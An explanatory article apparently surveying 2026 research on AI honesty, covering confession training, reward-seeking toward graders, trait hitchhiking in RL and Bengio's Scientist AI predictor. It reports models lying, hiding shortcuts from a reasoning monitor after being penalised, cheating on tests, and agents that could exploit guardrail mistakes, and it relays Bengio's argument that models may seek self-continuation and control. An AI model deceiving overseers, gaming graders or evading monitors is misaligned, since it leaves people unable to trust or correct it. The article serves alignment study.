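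The confession team replies that its tests used a different judge from the one in training, with a specific question about each kind of misbehaviour, so the model can't simply have learned the first judge's preferences. It also cites the weak-judge experiment, where the model had learned to deceive in its answers. But that experiment didn't include a comparison model trained on the same answers without confession training, so we don't know whether such a model would have confessed less.

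Anthropic's experiments started with models that lied, and in three of five unfamiliar tests, researchers had explicitly trained the model to lie about particular facts. Training on honest self-reports about other matters raised the average honesty rate across the five tests from 27% to 52%. The models still lied in nearly half of cases, but they became more honest about facts that the honesty training never mentioned. If the models learned only a habit of giving the right reports, that habit must have extended well beyond the training questions.

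This seems to work only if the training includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Another group trained a model to lie in half of its first answers and always tell the truth when asked about them afterwards. When the researchers left out the training to lie, training on the honest follow-ups had almost no effect on later tests. The original model already told the truth in every follow-up, so there was nothing to correct.

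The Anthropic team also tried to create a section of the output in which the model would always be honest, as it is meant to be in a confession. None of its attempts did better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking for an honest answer in that format. The model told the same lies in that section as elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers are more optimistic about a separate channel, partly because they can add confessions to a wide range of ordinary RL tasks instead of building special ones. They could test whether this makes the model more honest in confessions than in answers to ordinary follow-up questions by asking for the same report in an ordinary user message.

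### A penalty on the written reasoning

Confessions reward a model for disclosing a shortcut. Google accidentally did the opposite in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

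A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and a judge that reads only the reasoning cannot distinguish the two. Someone relying on that judge would have recorded a large improvement in honesty even though unmentioned shortcuts had become a larger share of those taken.

Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. In its safety report, which *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes, the company adds that it avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal. This keeps the reasoning more informative but can't guarantee that it is complete.

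### Honest to whom?

An experimenter can distinguish honesty from skill at pleasing a judge only when the two lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues created such a case in their promise-keeping experiment, where the late o3 checkpoint mostly did what it had learned the grader rewarded.

They had first tried teaching models about one party's preferences at a time, but this failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read invented documents in which EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Its behaviour matched what the law supposedly required, even though it was following the law only to please the leadership.

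Højmark and colleagues therefore test which party a model follows when two parties have conflicting preferences, about coding style as well as honesty. For example, one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. If the model mainly follows the grader, the first copy will use double marks and the second will use single ones. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

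The tests involved choices such as which quotation marks to use. Neither option is better, so the only obvious cause of a change in behaviour is which party the model is acting to please. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 followed the grader's preference more often as RL went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to anything it read.

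The promise-keeping results look worse when compared with the model's behaviour before it read any documents. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often then as it did after learning that the grader rewarded task completion, as we would expect if the model had assumed this all along. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer, perhaps because they all discussed honesty.

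An honesty bonus might change such a model quickly, but only by correcting its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training can do this without changing a model's underlying preferences. The model would learn that honesty is rewarded in these tasks and would pass an honesty test that resembled them, but it would have no reason to be honest anywhere it expected a different grader.

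The effect varies between models. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. So RLVR doesn't always teach a model to follow its grader. The two results don't show whether the difference comes from the model, the tasks or the amount of RL.

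There is also some evidence from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so its behaviour depended on that representation. Doing the same to its representation of the truth would show whether its reports depend on the truth or on the grader.

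Until someone does this, developers have to interpret test scores that either disposition could produce. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a new benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's newest models at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. The lower rates are progress if the models behave the same way in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some reason to think test results carry over, since models that did better on one of its tests also tended to do better in production. Models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so awareness of a test doesn't always inflate the score.

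### What varied training spreads

A trait can become more common in RL without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that response's weight, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones include "I checked this". If a round of training doubles the weight of correct answers, the covariance of $w$ and $z$ is 0.05 and $\bar w$ is 1.5. The phrase rises from 50% of answers to about 53%, although the training didn't reward the phrase itself and the model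 may not have checked anything.

In a small simulation with GRPO, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and those negatively correlated with it became rarer, as the equation predicts. A trait that no response displayed could not spread. Honest admissions can also become more common this way, but only if the model sometimes makes them and the responses that contain them tend to receive higher rewards.

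Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more detailed framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards.

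Varied training tasks favour general strategies because each task-specific trick receives fewer updates. If 1,000 updates all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can receive all of them. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick can receive only 10, while a strategy that works on every task, such as reward-seeking, can still receive 1,000. Using a toy model, the earlier paper *Physics of RL* found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very unlikely at the start. Multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor could offset each tenfold drop in its starting probability.

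Telling the truth can also work across many tasks, so variety does not by itself favour pleasing the judge. Suppose there are ten tasks, each worth one point, and judges accept only true reports in nine of them and only a convenient falsehood in the tenth. An honest model earns 9 points. A model that tries to work out what each judge wants and succeeds 85% of the time earns 8.5. Honesty scores higher because it is easier to carry out, which is much the same reason OpenAI gives for confessions. If the second model improves to 95%, it earns 9.5 and outscores the honest model.

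## Should beliefs be trained by prediction instead of reward?

Confessions, abstention penalties and calibration rewards are all attempts to improve what RL rewards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, would instead remove reward from the part of a system that reports what is true. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a system, called Scientist AI.

### The case against training on outcomes

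In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio traces unwanted goals to both pretraining and RL. In pretraining, models imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals from the text. RL then favours whatever gets results, which can include flattering or deceiving raters to win their approval. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, so a model may behave as if it sought them even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

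If RL adjusts a system's reports, training can select a report for its effect rather than its truth. Improving the world model or the reward doesn't solve this as long as the reward depends on what happens after the system answers. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) suggests modelling AI on the laws of physics instead. They have no preference about what happens, so a good simulator of them would be trustworthy.

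### Who said it, and is it true?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the main component, the Predictor. It takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is a prior, intended to be broad and neutral, over possible causal models of the world. The posterior is like a belief state that covers anything a sentence can describe.

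The dataset separates facts from claims. Measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems appear as facts. Almost everything else appears as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would appear as a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ included it in 2025.

The truth of the claim then becomes a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. When the Predictor learns that someone claimed $x$, it must include "$x$ is true" among the possible explanations. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and an independent researcher would report success with probability 80% if it works and 20% if it doesn't. One report of success raises the probability that the drug works to 80%, and a second from another independent researcher raises it to 94%. A hundred web pages that copy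 the first report don't change this probability, and neither does praise from the manufacturer, who would praise the drug whether or not it worked. A model trained only to predict text would learn from all those pages that people write that the drug works.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements to consider, such as "the author sells the drug". People can read these statements and check the probability the Predictor gives each one.

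### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The Predictor also learns from a score, which could be a proper scoring rule, so having a score is not what distinguishes RL from prediction. The important question is whether the system can improve its score by changing the world. Suppose a forecast of $q$ gives an event a probability of $p(q)$. Under the Brier reward, the expected reward changes with the forecast at a rate of

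$$2\big(p(q)-q\big)+p'(q)(2q-1)$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true probability. The second is the gain from changing that probability. In it, $p'(q)$ is how much a higher forecast raises the probability, and $2q-1$ is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. A proper scoring rule's guarantee that honesty is best holds only when forecasts don't affect outcomes, which makes the second term zero.

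Imagine a widely trusted system that forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces 0%, the chance of failure is 30%. Each percentage point added to the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise that chance by half a point.

| Forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | −0.20 |

Only the 60% forecast is still accurate once it is announced. At 60%, the first term is zero but the second is 0.1, so training on real outcomes would push the forecast higher. The forecaster gets the most reward by announcing that failure is certain, which is false and makes failure more likely, even though nobody rewarded it for bank failures. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

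Consequence-invariant training removes the second term. The Predictor learns from records that are fixed before training, so its forecasts cannot alter the answers it is scored against. It can still learn to predict what would happen to the bank if the system announced 60% or 100%. Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be correct once announced.

There may be several such forecasts. If depositors panic only when the forecast is above 50%, the chance of failure might be 90% above that point and 10% below it. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would then be accurate and score −0.09 on average, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them means deciding what should happen to the bank. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. In other cases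 no forecast is consistent, for example if a high forecast triggers a government rescue. The scaffold can then release the forecast closest to the probability that would result from releasing it.

This distinction is separate from the one between RL and supervised learning. Turtel and colleagues used RL to train a forecaster, but its forecasts could not affect the outcomes of the questions it was trained on, so the second term was zero. A human rater's approval, by contrast, is an effect of the reply. Supervised learning can also reintroduce the problem. Suppose a developer trains two forecasters on old records and keeps the one that scores better in use. If one announces 60% for banks like this and the other announces 100%, the developer will keep the second. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid selecting a Predictor by its accuracy after release, but they allow later training runs to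 include what happened as ordinary records.

### Steering while always being right

A forecaster can be accurate and still have a hidden goal, as one of their examples shows. A marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time. If the forecaster gives a move to the right any chance from 25% to 75%, that becomes the true chance. The forecaster could steer the marker towards +10 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right when the marker is below +10 and a 25% chance when it is above, and every forecast would be correct.

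To exclude this, Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance as a symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable given the past and the prior, swapping them must not change the Predictor's answers, apart from the labels. In the example, left and right are interchangeable around zero. A forecaster that gives "right" 75% at +5 must therefore give "left" 75% at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10, so it cannot steer to +10 from every position. It can still steer to zero, because that strategy is its own mirror image. How much protection this gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

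They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained network almost certainly won't have it, so they require the training process to have it instead, and make a separate argument about the networks that training produces.

### The safety argument

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

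Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. They group possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses and prove that, at any step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

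The proof is short, so the conclusion depends mainly on whether both quantities are small. To suggest that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users through 100 harmful turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns for this to happen. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make them all.

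The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, and a network's mistakes are often related. One bias, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If the same 1% of Predictors made every mistake, the share would be 1%. In Bottman and Oblomkov's simpler logic task, an update moved the verdict on every problem by about the same amount, which suggests this concern is realistic. Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad bias would tend to change the loss and so put the Predictor in a different band. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share in any band, so the bound has to cover that band too.

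The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that nothing in training rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible but doesn't give a value for $C_{\text{bad}}$. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare, but failing to find them would not prove it.

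The argument also works only if the exact posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. The theorem measures danger by that posterior's predictions, so it doesn't count hazards that the data give no reason to expect. It covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of it.

So far there is little evidence from built systems. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. LawZero's *Research* lists proposals and experiments on existing language models, but no results from a trained Scientist AI Predictor. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that their first intended use is monitoring other AI systems.

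Sutradhar and Roger's experiment with tagged statements gives some indirect evidence that a network can learn a syntax that marks facts. But most of their tagged statements were false, so a mistake in sorting facts from claims could teach the Predictor falsehoods very effectively.

### Can a system learn causes without acting?

The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that observation alone cannot identify causes. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may help them, or healthier patients may be more likely to take it. More records of the same kind won't settle the question, but a randomised trial can, because it assigns the drug at random.

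But the learner needs only the trial's results, and a fixed dataset can contain results from millions of experiments that other people chose and ran. A commenter on the essay adds that causes generally precede effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The reply was that a system relying on such clues would only index human knowledge. That claim is too strong when the dataset includes experimental results, because they could support causal conclusions that nobody has written down.

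The objection is stronger when nobody has run the right experiment. The Predictor could estimate what each possible experiment would show, and people or the scaffold could then choose one. This would probably be slower than letting a model explore for itself, and according to the essay, laboratories that allow exploration are likely to stay ahead. The size of that advantage will vary by task. In Ye and colleagues' forecasting study, better searches accounted for less than half of the gain.

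### Truths without labels

For most claims in the dataset, nobody can label the latent variable "$x$ is true". The factual syntax might therefore come to mean something else, such as "a careful textbook would say $x$", which could agree with the truth on nearly every labelled example. The probes that failed on negated sentences had a similar fault. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

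Bengio and colleagues reply that truth explains more of the data than any substitute. For example, a variable that tracked whether a textbook would state a claim could explain what textbooks contain, but not the measurements that later proved them wrong. A truth variable also has to fit paraphrases, translations and contradictions of the same claim. They present this argument about what a well-trained network should learn as an assumption to test. When asked which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of latent variables might drift, which he could not completely rule out.

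He also aims for less than a full solution. If the Predictor sorts statements into true, false and unknown, it might answer "unknown" even when it has enough information to answer "true" or "false". But with enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be reliable. That reliability is enough for a guardrail that blocks any action the Predictor cannot confidently call low-risk, though the guardrail may block many harmless actions.

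Real Predictors will only approximate the posterior, because calculating it exactly is generally infeasible. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximation errors make some probabilities wrong without giving the system an incentive to influence the world, and that wide safety margins and abstention can limit the damage. Their argument addresses the worry about hidden goals better than the worry about harm. If the guardrail mistakenly underestimates the risk of releasing a toxin recipe, the result is as bad as if it had done so deliberately. The guarantee against overconfidence also covers only typical queries, so an attacker could search for the rare ones where it fails.

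### Building an agent from a predictor

Many users want a system that writes software or books a trip, not one that only estimates probabilities. A predictor can support such a system. The scaffold could generate several possible actions and use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve the user's goal and to cause harm. It could then reject the risky ones and choose the best of the rest. The goal would be written in code that people can inspect.

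However, a search for good actions can also find the predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that proposes 10,000 harmful plans will get about ten accepted. An agent trained to get its plans accepted could find such plans much faster. Bengio acknowledges that designers must prevent agents from exploiting the guardrail. The safety theorem doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a subject of current research.

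A less restrictive design would combine a world model trained only to predict with a separate policy trained on reward. The policy could consult the world model, but reward updates would not change the world model's weights. MuZero does not separate the two this way. Bengio and colleagues are stricter. They say learned components that choose which tools to use should count as successful when they improve the Predictor's accuracy, not when they achieve some result in the world.

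Keeping the world model separate from reward training would protect the maintenance robot's estimate of how often the sticky door opens, but not its note to the owner, because the owner would still reward good news. The owner should therefore get the estimate directly from the world model.

Reward could still affect the estimate through the data if the world model keeps learning from the robot's experience, because the policy determines which doors the robot tries and when. A robot rewarded for avoiding failures might push the door only in dry weather, leaving the model with no recent evidence about wet days. Letting the owner choose some of the tests would reduce this problem, though some pushes would fail.
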